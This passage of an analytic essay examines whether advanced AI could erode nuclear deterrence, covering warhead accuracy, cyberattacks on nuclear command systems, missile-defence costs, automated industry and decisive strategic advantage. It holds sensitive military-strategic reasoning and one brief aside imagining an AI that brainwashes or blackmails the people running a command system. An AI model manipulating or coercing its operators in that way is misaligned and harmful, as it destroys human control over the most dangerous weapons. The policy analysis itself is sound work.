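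More accurate missiles can destroy a silo with fewer and less powerful warheads. The distance at which a blast can destroy a silo grows roughly with the cube root of its power, so halving the miss distance allows a warhead about an eighth as powerful. In 2017 Lieber and Press noted that several countries had short- and medium-range missiles that would land within 50 metres of the target half the time. At that accuracy a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons), and at 10 to 15 metres a 0.3-kiloton warhead would be enough. Pimpale thinks AI could help make missiles more accurate, because much of the remaining work is in guidance software.

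A lower death toll could make an attack easier for leaders to contemplate. To destroy a silo, a warhead normally explodes at ground level, which throws up a lot of radioactive dust. A 1986 study estimated that fallout from an attack on American silos with half-megaton warheads would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. Pimpale thinks a very accurate attack with tiny warheads might kill only tens of thousands.

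However, tiny warheads work only against targets whose exact position the attacker knows. The attacker would still need large warheads to bombard an area where a launcher might be, or to destroy a submarine from a distance. So the low estimate applies to an attack on a rival that has kept most of its weapons at their bases, and would be far too low if the rival had spread them out.

A defender protects its silo-based missiles mainly by being ready to launch them on warning of an attack. But missiles from submarines near its coast could arrive within 10 minutes, and Lieber and Press thought Russia's leaders would need at least 15 to understand what was happening and respond. Such an attack would depend little on AI, because the missiles already exist.

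### Command and control

An attacker could try to block the order to use nuclear weapons instead of destroying them all. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten a system like this. A cyberattack might disable early warning or delay launch orders long enough for the attacker to find more of the weapons.

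AI can already find weaknesses in software and write programs that exploit them, and Pimpale gives Anthropic's model Mythos as an example. He thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but might confuse the defender, slow its response or make it doubt its warnings.

Much of the software in nuclear command systems is old, and Pimpale is almost certain that it contains weaknesses. But an attacker can't probe it as freely as ordinary software, because people would be watching the network and many of its parts aren't connected to the internet. The attacker would also have to stay hidden until the day of the war and then disable several separate systems at once.

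The attacker also couldn't safely test its malware on the real network, because, as Winter-Levy points out, a test might look like the beginning of a nuclear attack. It would have to practise on a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. AI could also help defenders find weaknesses before an enemy does.

Isolating computers from the internet is useful but imperfect. The Stuxnet virus spread to isolated computers, and Pimpale suggests that AI could help spies find resentful former employees of military contractors. Fearon recommends stricter isolation and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. If they use each code only once, no amount of computing power will help an outsider guess the next one. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, though he thinks such an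 AI would create even bigger problems.

Advanced AI may not be able to overcome some limits on physical attacks against the system. Lalwani mentions command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. Pimpale estimates that a 1.2-megaton earth-penetrating warhead could destroy the Russian bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen, 300 metres down, but probably not America's Cheyenne Mountain complex, at 610 metres. A 9.6-megaton weapon would be enough to destroy either. An attacker would need bigger bombs and a way to deliver them, and AI would help only indirectly.

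Submarines are easier to cut off from command than silos, because few radio signals penetrate seawater. The United States sends its submarines orders by very low frequency radio from large stations on land, which would be easy targets. Aircraft that trail long antennas can take over, but they transmit with only about a ninth of the power, so Pimpale thinks an attacker could jam their signals. Silos can be connected by many buried cables, and with enough of them, it is easier to attack the silos than the cables.

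Cutting communications or killing the leadership would not necessarily prevent retaliation, however. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Russia has a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for use if its leaders are dead. Winter-Levy described it as automatic, but according to Pimpale, the evidence suggests that it lets officers in a bunker decide whether to launch.

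Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect more countries to adopt backup launch arrangements if AI threatens their command systems. A government could give more people the authority to launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. These measures would protect its ability to retaliate but raise the risk of accidental or unauthorised launch. Fearon notes that the damage from a cyberattack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender repaired its communications.

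### Is the search too hard for any computer?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further than the other sceptics. According to Fearon, Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that the sensor fusion needed for a splendid first strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that the calculation required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer, even a quantum one, could finish it.

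Tracking many objects at once is a good example of this. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 similar trucks, then photographs 20 trucks again later. The trucks in the two pictures can be matched in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways. Computers can find the best match between two pictures quickly, but with three or more the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method always finds the best answer quickly. Each decoy adds another object to match.

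Claims that a problem is intractable often rest on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

Even an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms might not be enough for the attacker, because a problem whose difficulty grows more slowly than exponentially can still take too many steps to be practical. For example, if the number of steps fell from 2^n to 2^√n, a problem with n = 10,000 would still take 2^100 steps, or about 40,000 years on a computer performing a billion billion steps a second.

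A better objection to Geist is that NP-hardness only means that finding the best answer is hard in the worst case. Airlines, for example, find good schedules every day by solving NP-hard problems approximately. An attacker would need to solve only the case in front of it, although its answer would have to be nearly perfect and the defender would be trying to make that case difficult. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's argument but says he might not go that far.

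The sceptics don't need the strong version. As Fearon presents it, the argument also relies on some information being missing, and better algorithms can't supply it. For example, a computer may have nothing to find if a submarine's sound never rises above the noise at any sensor. Even a superintelligence can't predict a route that the captain chooses by tossing a coin in private.

### How sure could an attacker be?

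Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the chance for each target rises to 99.9%, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 90%. With the 799 targets in Lieber and Press's plan, even 99.9% for each would give only a 45% chance of destroying them all.

Sending two warheads to each target works well against random faults, such as a broken motor, but does nothing if both warheads go to the same decoy. If each warhead has a 99% chance of success and they fail independently, both will fail only once in 10,000 attempts, and the chance of destroying all 100 targets rises to 99%.

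The assumption of independence doesn't hold when errors are shared like that. One wrong belief about where China hides its launchers could cause the attacker to miss all of them, and an AI trained to recognise one kind of decoy might fail to recognise any of another kind. If there is a 5% chance of an error that would save even one weapon, the chance of complete success can't be higher than 95%, however many warheads the attacker sends.

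Shared causes of failure can also help the attacker. Suppose the only thing that could go wrong is a single fault, which has a 1% chance of occurring and would spare all 100 targets. Each target still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all 100 is now 99%, instead of the 37% it would be if failures were independent. An attacker therefore has to know both how likely each failure is and how the failures are connected.

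The attacker could learn some of this in peacetime. It could track submarines for months, checking its estimates whenever they returned to port, and fire missiles at test ranges. But it could never rehearse the whole attack with a real enemy reacting. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could calculate a reliable chance of success for thousands of steps that nobody has carried out together. A simulation would have to assume answers to the questions that worry the attacker.

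How sure an attacker needs to be depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper mainly about the race to build AGI, gives a formula for the nuclear case as a comparison:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V* is the minimum value of victory that makes a first strike worthwhile, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal. D is the damage from retaliation if some of the arsenal survives, and I is the cost of carrying out the attack. Tan assumes that a country that waits will survive and lose nothing.

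To see how much π matters, let D be 100 and I be 1. The last column of the table drops the assumption that waiting is safe. It assumes that victory brings no prize and that an enemy attack would also do 100 units of damage, and it shows how likely that attack would have to be for a first strike to make sense.

| Chance of destroying each of 100 targets | π | V* | Chance of enemy attack that would justify striking first |
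|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.37 | 173 | 64% |
| 99.9% | 0.90 | 12 | 11% |

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each target, a strike makes sense only if victory is worth far more to it than everything it might lose in retaliation. At 99.9%, victory would have to be worth only about an eighth of those losses. A small technical improvement can therefore reverse a leader's decision, especially in a crisis. A defender can likewise make itself much safer by lowering the attacker's chances from 99.9% to 99% per target, perhaps with some cheap decoys.

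### What is destroying 90% worth?

Tan's formula assigns a failed attack the same loss, D, whether one enemy warhead survives or a thousand. In a real war, the loss would be far greater if a thousand survived. Destroying 90% of the warheads in China's stockpile would leave about 62, and destroying 90% of those in Russia's would leave about 440.

Strategists have debated for decades whether such an attack would achieve anything. Winter-Levy says most academics think it would not, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. On this view, trying to threaten a rival's nuclear forces is both pointless and dangerous. The American government has long disagreed and pursued damage limitation. Supporters of this policy value any large cut in losses. They also argue that a country able to reduce its losses can more easily convince enemies that it is willing to escalate, which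 may help deter them.

Supporters of damage limitation argue that destroying weapons that would otherwise hit cities saves lives. This is hard to dispute once a nuclear war has started, but it is a much weaker reason to start one. Destroying 90% of the enemy's warheads would prevent much less than 90% of the deaths if the enemy aimed the rest at the largest cities first. The 90% is also only an average, and the actual result might depend on whether the attacker missed a single fully loaded submarine.

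Partial success would matter most when leaders thought war was coming anyway. If destroying 90% of the enemy's weapons would cut a country's losses by two-thirds, the crisis-stability rule given earlier implies that striking first would look better once the chance of an enemy attack exceeded one in three. Fearon considers a planned attack in calm times unlikely, even if AI makes success more likely. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, adds that what leaders believe about AI may matter more than what it can do.

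The risk would also depend on how the weaker side responded. A country that expected to lose 90% of its weapons in a first strike could build more and hide them better, which would make an attack less attractive. It could also let junior officers launch missiles without orders from the top or make its launchers drive faster, and Winter-Levy warns that both would make accidents more likely. So even if AI never made a splendid first strike possible, the fear of one could raise the annual risk of nuclear war.

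## Could automated industry make nuclear retaliation ineffective?

If a country could shoot down the missiles that survived its attack on a rival's nuclear weapons, it would not need to find every submarine and launcher. Destroying 90% of them might be enough. No country can do this against a large arsenal today, but Pimpale thinks a country far ahead in AI might, because automation could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they shoot down.

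### Why missile defence has failed against large arsenals

The United States has worked on defences against ballistic missiles for more than 65 years, at a cost of about $400 billion in 2020 dollars. Yet the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concludes that no system has proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles. Israel's Iron Dome works well, but it protects small areas from small, short-range rockets.

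The defence has three chances to stop a missile during its flight of about half an hour:

- In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the rocket is still burning. It is bright, fairly slow and carries all its warheads, but an interceptor has to be close by to reach it in time.
- In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes on the longest routes. The defence has the most time here, but the missile can release decoys that look like warheads to radar and heat sensors.
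- In the terminal phase, the warheads fall through the atmosphere in less than a minute. Interceptors have to be very near the target, so each battery protects only a small area.

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that American defences would probably stop a single missile but would succeed far less often against a barrage. An attacker can fire many missiles at once, choose their direction and add decoys, which usually cost much less than interceptors.

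Strategists summarise this problem with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a ratio of ten to one, so the attacker can bankrupt the defender by building more missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on missile defences in a 1972 treaty, partly to avoid such a race. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

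### How good would a defence have to be?

Suppose ten missiles with one warhead each survive a first strike, and the defence has a 90% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That chance would be much lower if many more missiles survived.

| Surviving warheads | Chance that none gets through at 90% each | Average number that get through | Rate needed for a 90% chance that none does |
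|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 1 | 99.0% |
| 62 (a tenth of China's stockpile) | 0.15% | 6 | 99.83% |
| 440 (a tenth of Russia's) | almost zero | 44 | 99.98% |

A second layer of defence that also stopped 90% would raise the combined rate to 99%, unless the same decoys fooled both layers.

Even so, a mediocre defence could make a first strike much more tempting. The attacker described earlier had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets. If each target were a single missile, a defence with a 90% chance of stopping each surviving missile would raise the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from 37% to 90%. The defence would help much less if the surviving target were a submarine with 20 missiles. Even if each missile carried only one warhead, the chance of stopping all 20 would be 12%.

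The American Physical Society points out that a defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but rivals start responding to it immediately because they have to plan for the possibility that it will work.

### How many interceptors would it take?

Intercepting missiles during the boost phase would avoid most of the trouble with decoys. Ships and aircraft often can't get close enough to launch sites deep inside Russia or China, so planners have proposed putting interceptors in orbit. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the launch sites to intercept a missile.

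Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimated how many interceptors such a system would need, using a method from 1990. An interceptor can reach targets within a radius r, which is its speed multiplied by the time left between its release and the end of the missile's burn. For missiles launched from one small area, the number needed in orbit per missile is roughly

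N = 4R² sin L / r²

where R is the Earth's radius and L is the highest latitude the system covers. Because r is squared, halving the time available quadruples the number of interceptors. The table applies the formula to interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres a second and cover launch sites up to North Korea's northern border.

| Delay before release | Missile burns for 190 seconds | Missile burns for 100 seconds |
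|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | about 330 | about 2,280 |
| 30 seconds | about 270 | about 1,410 |
| 15 seconds | about 230 | about 960 |

With a 30-second delay, stopping four missiles that burned for 100 seconds would require about 5,600 interceptors, which agrees with the "over 5,000" that Stein and colleagues give for a handful of North Korean missiles. North Korea may not be able to build such a fast-burning missile yet, but the physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that it would need to be only about 5% heavier than a normal missile. A small increase in missile weight could therefore make the required defence five times as large.

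AI could help by shortening the delay. Cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 would more than halve the number of interceptors needed against fast-burning missiles. But a 15-second delay would leave people almost no time to decide, and the system might shoot down a peaceful space launch by mistake.

### Two figures that need checking

Winter-Levy said on 80,000 Hours that the United States was talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The number probably comes from *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit* (Harrison, 2025), which priced six possible designs, the most expensive at $3.6 trillion over 20 years. But Harrison designed that one to defeat salvos of hundreds of missiles, as well as drones, aircraft and cruise missiles, and he thought it would still let some through.

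North Korea has fewer than ten operational intercontinental missiles and might have about 50 by 2035, according to the US intelligence estimate in The Korea Daily's *North Korea could possess 50 ICBMs by 2035, U.S. intelligence warns*. Several estimates for limited defences are much lower than $3.5 trillion:

- In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put the cost of space interceptors against a limited number of missiles at $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years, as Space War reported. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that this meant only "one or two" North Korean missiles, with technology more than a decade old.
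- Harrison's design for defending the United States against long-range missiles mainly from the ground would cost about $406 billion.
- In 2026 the CBO estimated $1.2 trillion for a broad national system. Its 7,800 space interceptors would cost $743 billion and could engage about ten missiles at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*.

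So $3.5 trillion is several times too high for a defence against North Korea's present arsenal. Winter-Levy's point still holds, though. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes the budget office as concluding that even its $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

The other figure appears in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether a large lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. It claims the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one Hwasong-18, North Korea's solid-fuel intercontinental missile. The essay cites no source, but the number may come from the American Physical Society, whose study group analysed defences against the Hwasong-18, including attacks by one missile and by ten.

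The figure of 1,600 interceptors is about the right size. Harrison uses a rule of thumb of 1,000 interceptors in orbit for each missile in a salvo, and the CBO's system works out at 780 per missile. The formula above gives only a few hundred for a missile that burns for about three minutes, partly because it assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly. Nearly all of the 1,600 would be out of range when the missile took off, and the defence would fire only one or two. Missiles launched from widely separated places would meet different parts of the constellation, so 100 scattered missiles would not require 160,000 interceptors.

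### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025 and promised that it would be nearly 100% effective within about three years. Its first goal is now more modest. The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that it would give priority to defending against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by "rogue" states, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, will mostly connect existing systems. The second, due by 2035, is supposed to add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

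Space interceptors are still at an early stage. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Guetlein expects the programme to cost $185 billion over ten years. He says outside estimators misunderstand its design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it.

Funding is also uncertain. Congress provided $24 billion for missile defence in 2025, outside the regular budget, and Trump wanted to fund much of the next year's work the same way. The Senate majority leader said in September that this was unlikely. In November, Senate appropriators sharply cut the Golden Dome request in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Guetlein had warned that the effort would probably end without the additional funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*.

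### Could AI make interceptors cheap?

Pimpale expects AI to change these economics by the mid-2030s. His argument has four steps:

1. AI automates most of the office work in aerospace, including design, analysis of tests, contracts and compliance with regulations.
2. This work accounts for most of the cost of military hardware, so costs fall by about a factor of ten.
3. The fall happens only in the country that leads in AI. Its rivals pay the old prices.
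4. The leader can then build interceptors for less than its rivals spend on missiles, and adding missiles no longer restores their ability to retaliate.

His evidence for the second step includes the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28% to 48% of their spending, and overheads such as finance and legal work make up 21% to 22%. Production makes up the remaining 31% to 51%. Components could also get cheaper. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand dollars, because the maker has to recover design and testing costs from a small number of sales.

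These figures support a large saving but not a tenfold one. If AI made all research and overheads free, total costs would fall by a factor of two at one company and about three at the other. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by 70% to 80%. This is possible because some production work is office work, but the rest is welding, assembly, materials and launch operations. If the saving has to be tenfold, Pimpale's forecast probably depends on better robots, although he says it does not.

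Mass production would also reduce how much automating design saves on each interceptor. A country that ordered 50,000 would spread the cost of design over all of them, so design would be a much smaller share of each one's price.

Even a tenfold saving might not be enough. In Pimpale's example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold drop would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile. Launch costs are another obstacle for interceptors based in orbit. SpaceX charges customers about $4,200 per kilogram, so launching a 40-kilogram interceptor, the lightest that Stein and colleagues consider, would cost about $168,000. Launching a 500-kilogram one would cost $2.1 million.

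The result also depends heavily on how many interceptors each missile requires. The table below uses $30 million for a ground- or ship-based interceptor, about the current price of the US Navy's SM-3 Block IIA, and assumes three shots at each object. For space interceptors, it uses Stein and colleagues' lowest price, $1.3 million, and excludes launch costs.

| Defence | Interceptors per enemy missile | Cost now | Cost after a tenfold fall |
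|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-based, no decoys | 3 | $90 million | $9 million |
| Ground-based, ten convincing decoys | 33 | $990 million | $99 million |
| Space-based | 1,000 | $1.3 billion | $130 million |

Suppose the enemy's missile costs $50 million and carries one warhead. A tenfold fall in the price of the ground-based defence would then reverse its cost-exchange ratio, but only if the enemy used no decoys. So AI's ability to recognise decoys may matter more than its effect on factory costs. Winter-Levy thinks machine learning could help with this, but it would need reliable data about enemy decoys. The enemy could hide its decoys until a war, or stage missile tests to feed the algorithms misleading data.

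Testing also takes time. AI can design an interceptor in a simulation, but engineers still have to fly it, find out why it missed and try again. Automated factories could supply enough hardware to run many tests in parallel, but engineers still wouldn't have the enemy's real missiles to test against.

The third step, that only the leader's costs fall, is perhaps the weakest. If the rival's costs also fell tenfold, the ratio would return to ten to one. The leader would therefore have to finish its defence before the rival acquired similar AI. A two-year lead would not help much if the defence took five years to build. The rival also starts with hundreds or thousands of warheads it has already paid for, and the leader would have to build enough interceptors to counter those before any race in new weapons began.

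### An economy of machines that build machines

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, argues that the number of workers limits how fast industry can grow today, because new factories need people to run them. He thinks that once AI can control robots as skilfully as people control their hands, robots can build factories that make more robots, and industry can keep doubling until it runs short of energy, land or minerals.

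The doubling time depends on how quickly each part of this system can produce enough to replace itself. Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and with good enough software one might replace several workers. Solar panels in sunny places already generate the energy used to make them in less than a year. Shulman admits that rapid expansion would be less efficient, because companies would have to build new factories before getting full use out of the old ones. He still thinks industry could double every few months, and that energy supply could eventually double every month. Duckweed, a small water plant, doubles in a couple of days, so growth this fast is physically possible.

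Shulman thinks such an economy could overwhelm a nuclear deterrent. It could build thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. It could also send huge numbers of insect-sized drones into a rival's territory to find and sabotage its nuclear weapons. Against a country one or two years behind, he says, it "might be no contest", and the leader might disarm its rival with hardly any deaths on either side.

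A one-year lead matters more when economies grow faster. If two economies follow the same growth path and one is ahead by time T, it is larger by a factor of 2^(T/d), where d is the doubling time. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so a one-year lead makes an economy about 5% larger. With a doubling time of three months, it would be 16 times larger, and with one month, 4,096 times larger. Harrison's largest design would take up to a quarter of the American defence budget in its most expensive year. If the economy and the budget were 16 times larger and prices stayed the same, it would take less than 2%.

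Shulman's argument is therefore much less sensitive than Pimpale's to the price of an interceptor. It depends instead on doubling times far shorter than any industrial economy has achieved. In the interview, he thought such a transformation was more likely than not to begin within 20 years, but his military conclusions also require one country to keep the technology to itself through several doublings. The rival would also need only to get a few bombs through, not to match the leader's industry.

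### How could a weaker country still retaliate?

The cheapest way to counter a missile defence is to give it more targets. A country can load extra warheads on its missiles, add decoys, or build crude missiles with no warhead. It can also put each warhead on its own small rocket stage, so that after the main rocket burns out, one interceptor can destroy only one warhead. According to Stein and colleagues, Russia tested this arrangement in 2017.

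A rival could also attack the defence. Interceptors in orbit follow predictable paths and cannot be hidden. A 1990 study by an American weapons laboratory estimated that undefended space interceptors would cost about 40 times as much as the small ground-launched weapons needed to destroy them. Real anti-satellite weapons are probably more expensive than the study assumed, and a leading country with very cheap automated production might replace its losses. But a nuclear explosion in orbit could damage many satellites at once, and American officials say Russia is developing a weapon for this purpose.

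A country can also bypass the defence. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles to a coastal city. Ships could launch low-flying cruise missiles. Agents could smuggle bombs across a border, possibly years in advance. Winter-Levy compares this to Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields, which used weapons smuggled deep into Russia.

Smuggled bombs would be a dangerous kind of deterrent. The government that planted them would have to let the enemy know or suspect that they existed, which would start a search. If the enemy found one, it might treat this as an act of war. The bombs would also be far from the people meant to control them, so theft or unauthorised use would be more likely. A leader with Shulman's swarms of tiny drones might also be good at finding them.

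*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also considers doomsday devices, such as an engineered disease or an enormous bomb that a country would set off on its own territory to spread long-lasting fallout around the world. Interceptors could not stop these weapons, because they do not have to travel to a target. But the threat to use one is hard to believe, because it would kill the country's own people and people in neutral countries. An automatic trigger would make the threat more believable, but it would carry the same risk of accident as the automatic launch systems described earlier.

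A desperate country would probably keep some way to retaliate even against a very good missile defence. But the remaining methods are harder to control than missiles on submarines, and a leader might doubt that they would work. A country that relied on them might deter a deliberate attack but run a higher annual risk of accidental war.

### The leader's speed and the rival's

Most of these replies take time, so a country is vulnerable if its rival's advance arrives before its own reply is ready. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the hypothetical example of the United States having a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. Washington would have been strongly tempted to use it. In reality, such weapons developed slowly enough for each side to protect itself.

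Suppose the leader's new capability works b years after its programme starts, the rival notices the programme n years after it starts, and the rival adapts a years after noticing. The window of vulnerability then lasts n + a − b years, or doesn't open if that number is negative. The values below are only illustrations.

| Leader's advance | b | n | a | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital defence built at today's speed | 10 | 0 | 5 | none |
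| Orbital defence built by automated factories | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 2.25 years |
| The same, but the rival also has automated factories | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | none |
| Secret leap in intelligence analysis | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.25 years |

The second and fourth windows are equally long, but for different reasons. A vast building programme is almost impossible to hide. For example, anyone with a telescope can watch SpaceX's Starlink satellites pass, of which there are about 10,500. A rival would see a fleet of interceptors going up and would know roughly what it had to beat, but would have difficulty acting fast enough.

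A rival might see no sign of a leap in the leader's intelligence analysis. The leader could find the rival's hidden launchers by running better software in its existing data centres, on images and signals it already collects. The rival might already have cheap countermeasures, such as netting and decoys, but no reason to deploy them quickly. The best protection is to adopt such measures before there is any sign that they are needed, which in effect reduces n to zero.

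A secret advantage is also hard to use for anything except a surprise attack. If the leader threatened its rival openly, the rival would start moving and hiding its weapons, and the advantage might disappear within months. The leader might prefer to wait and keep watching. Even if the leader knew where the weapons were, it might still need to visibly build up missiles or interceptors before it could strike with confidence.

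Visible programmes could provoke the kind of preemptive war that Brundage fears, in which the rival attacks the satellites or the factories. Pimpale thinks the rival could also try to sabotage the leader's AI training or disrupt its supply of chips, but only early on, because sabotage would achieve little once the leader had trained very capable AI. Attacks on data centres would probably start a war.

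The American advantage over Soviet submarines described earlier came and went over two decades, so such advantages can last a long time even between rivals with similar technology. AI could shorten them if both sides can adapt quickly. It could also make one last indefinitely if the leader improves so fast that each of the rival's countermeasures is obsolete before it is ready.

This is why *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats nuclear deterrence mainly as a way to gain time. China has its own AI industry, so it could use the time to build better defences and more varied weapons, which would gain it more time. Russia has a much larger arsenal but, according to the essay, almost no ability to compete in AI. Unless China or another country supplied it with chips and models, it could hold out for a while but not catch up.

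## Would a dominant AI power end the danger?

If one country's lead in AI kept growing, its rivals might end up with no weapons that worked against it and no prospect of building any. Some people think this would end the danger of nuclear war, since a war needs at least two sides able to fight. Their argument has four premises:

1. One actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others.
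2. It removes its rivals' nuclear weapons or makes them useless.
3. It prevents anyone from rebuilding them.
4. It never uses its own nuclear weapons, and it does not break apart into factions that might.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this outcome a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-maker at the top, able to defeat any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control matters such as taxes and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that did little except keep the peace. Bostrom thought that a singleton would probably form eventually, and that a good one could solve problems that independent states cannot, such as arms races.

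In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, calls a lead decisive only if its owner might plausibly be willing to use it. For example, a germ that killed 99% of humanity might let a terrorist group dominate the world, but no democracy would release it.

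Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a country almost sure to win, from an overwhelming one, which lets it win with almost no harm to itself. The difference matters a great deal here because a country could be sure of victory and still lose several cities.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang make another distinction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), between "subnuclear dominance" and a "strategic monopoly" on power. A country with subnuclear dominance could win any contest that stayed below the nuclear threshold, but its rivals could still destroy its cities. Only a strategic monopoly would satisfy the second premise. Goldstein and Salib think a country with only subnuclear dominance would win proxy wars easily and might fight more of them.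 The danger wouldn't end, but all-out nuclear war need not become much more likely as long as the country didn't invade a state that still had nuclear weapons.

### Getting far enough ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a few months might be enough, because AI that does AI research could go from human level to far above it in that time. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he says superintelligence would bring a military advantage perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying this advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

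Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in AI's abilities would be decisive. If AI advances through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would also have to stop rivals from stealing its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where only the top level keeps out the best-funded foreign spies. A rival that stole a model would still need enough chips to run it. The Center for a New American Security (2026) points out that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence.

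A rival that expects another country's AI lead to become decisive has a reason to act before it does. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and so deter each other from trying to dominate. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. Delaney lists what China might do to an American project, from mildest to most extreme: a cyberattack, covert sabotage, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes on data centres, and a nuclear explosion high above the United States to destroy electronics.

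Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. He gives a 60% chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply a 25% chance that Chinese threats or attacks work and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome most likely to lead to nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a project that looked harmless, but they think clear evidence that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself could change that.

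The dominant power could try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might promise never to threaten another country's survival. One problem is that a penalty for breaking the promise might seem large today but trivial to a country that AI had made immensely rich. Another is that the leaders who made the promise might change their minds or lose office.

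But the reassurance doesn't have to be complete. Suppose a preventive war would certainly stop the American project and would be 30% as bad for China as losing its independence. China would then prefer war only if it saw more than a 30% chance of losing its independence. If China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, American promises have to bring the perceived chance that it would abuse that advantage below 30%. If China thinks such an advantage is only 50% likely, the perceived chance of abuse only has to be below 60%.

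### Five ways to disarm a rival

The fastest way to disarm a rival would be a surprise attack on its nuclear forces. Even very advanced AI might not make such an attack work, and Delaney thinks an attempt might leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. Nearly all the danger would come within a day or so. If the attacker used nuclear weapons, even complete success would mean a one-sided nuclear war. If it used drones and cyberattacks, success might kill few people, but failure could still bring nuclear retaliation.

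*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a slower method, in which the leader makes a series of demands that each seem too small to justify nuclear war. For example, the United States could build up overwhelming conventional forces and then press China to accept Taiwan's independence. Meanwhile, it could use deniable automated attacks to hold back Chinese industry and military research.

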